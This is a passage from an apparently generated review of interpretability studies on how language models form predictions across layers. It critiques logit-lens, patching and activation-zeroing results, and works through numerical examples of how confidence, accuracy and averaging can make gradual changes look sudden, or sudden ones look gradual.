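| Qwen 2.5 32B (64) | 0.38 / 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.23 / 0.66 / 0.95 |

In all three models, the two states are furthest apart in the middle layers, while the difference between their predictions keeps growing until the final layer. However, the cosine distance between the logits falls in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, but not in GPT-2. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late states still distinguish the two meanings, but in a way that cosine distance between states doesn't capture well.

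Growing confidence can produce part of this pattern. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 in one context, and 1 and 2 in the other. The KL divergence between the predictions is 0.46 nats. Tripling all the scores raises it to 2.72 nats, although the cosine distance between the two sets of scores doesn't change. The paper's description of the lens also doesn't mention the normalisation before the output matrix. If the lens omits it, the growth of the residual stream with depth would itself increase the divergence.

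The near-complete effect of late swaps is limited evidence about where predictions form. It can occur only if the researchers measured the prediction at the swapped word itself, and in that case any transformer would give the same result at the top layer. Swaps in the middle layers are more informative because they change most of the top predictions but not all of them.

Zeroing the activations at one layer reveals clearer differences between the models. In GPT-2, it removes nearly all of the difference between the two contexts when applied at layers up to about 6, and much less at later layers. In Qwen, the effect drops around layer 30. In Llama, the distance between states shrinks by only about 4 to 14%, but the divergence between predictions falls by 95 to 100% whichever layer is zeroed.

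Llama's result may partly be an artefact of the measure. The divergence in its last layers is extremely large and sometimes infinite, so making the predictions slightly less confident could remove nearly all of it. How much of the state the researchers zeroed is also uncertain, because zeroing it at every position would make the two contexts indistinguishable at any depth. They found no architectural explanation for the difference and didn't test it statistically.

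### Gradual growth or a threshold

A model's answer can change suddenly even when the change inside the model is gradual. Suppose five layers each add 0.8 to the logit difference between a new answer and an old one, so that it rises evenly from −2 to +2. The last two columns show the same process with logit differences five times as large. The probabilities are calculated as if these two tokens were the only options.

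| After layer | Logit difference | Top token | Probability of new answer | Larger difference | Probability of new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | old | 0.12 | −10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −1.2 | old | 0.23 | −6 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.4 | old | 0.40 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | +0.4 | new | 0.60 | +2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | +1.2 | new | 0.77 | +6 | 1.00 |
| 5 | +2.0 | new | 0.88 | +10 | 1.00 |

The top token changes at layer 3 in both cases, though that layer contributes no more than any other. With the larger differences, even the probability seems to jump there.

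Similarly, the accuracy of Olmo's base model on the colour questions rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The right letter's lead in logits was still small at that point and kept growing until training ended at about 652,000 steps. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of this lead, because an answer counts as correct however small the lead is.

Averaging causes the opposite error by making abrupt changes look gradual. If the answers to 100 prompts each change in a single layer, with five changing at each of 20 layers, the average rises evenly. Lys and colleagues found no sharply defined layer where Gemma's readings move from the current token to the next one, and they note that the depth of this shift can vary between tokens in the same sequence. In one example sentence, the state at "chord" decodes to the next word, "into", from layer 18, while the state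 at "musical" still decodes to "musical" until layer 20. The steady rise in the success of trained lenses is also an average over many positions, so it doesn't show that each prediction forms gradually.

Several of the sharp transitions reported for patching are therefore uncertain. The proposed transition at 62 to 71% of depth is based on whether a swap flips the output. The jump that Variengien and Winsor report at layer 15 of Pythia-2.8b is a jump in accuracy. The calendar change point marks where two curves cross, which happens at a single depth even if both curves change slowly.

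*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports another such transition in Pythia-6.9B, found by replacing the last position's state in an MMLU question with the state from a sentiment question. The model still answers with a letter from A to D when the swap is made in an early layer, but answers "positive" or "negative" when it is made later. The paper interprets this as a switch from collecting the valid options to choosing among them, and the tuned lens shows the switch at about the same depth. But the experiment measures only the kind of answer the model gives, and the architecture determines the result at the first and last layers. The agreement with the tuned lens is better evidence for where the change happens than for how sharp it is.

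Early stopping has a similar limitation. According to *Detecting the Semantic Fixed Point*, stopping a model once its internal state is barely changing cuts computation by about a third with little loss of accuracy. This suggests the answer has often settled by then, but its probability could still be rising.

The result at layer 24 in Olmo holds up better. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured it in logits as well as probabilities, and averaging logits over prompts can't create a step that individual prompts lack. Patching a single head in that layer also reproduces the effect. The two-layer transfer in Llama-3-8B's arithmetic also holds up, because the model still gave the right answers when the researchers blocked communication between tokens in all later layers.

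Both results concern how information arrives at the last position. In Olmo, the letter's score then grows over several layers, mainly 26 to 29, and this growth also appears in the logits. That fits the evidence from layer skipping that late layers refine a prediction, although here a few heads in particular layers produce much of the increase.

### Words prepared at earlier positions

A model may also prepare a word before reaching the position where it outputs that word. The most direct evidence comes from the rhyme study, in which steering at a line break changed the later rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but not in the other two models. Qwen3-14B's early answers about diagnosis codes are weaker evidence, because the researcher forced the model to give them. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* adds indirect evidence from recalled facts with three-token answers. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the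 top rank at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The model might have prepared the later tokens while producing the first, but once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict without preparation. First tokens of longer answers also appeared later than one-token answers, at about layer 25 instead of 15, and the paper suggests that the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. Longer answers may instead be rarer and harder to recall, so testing for anticipation would require changing the later part of an answer in the model's state before it writes the first token.
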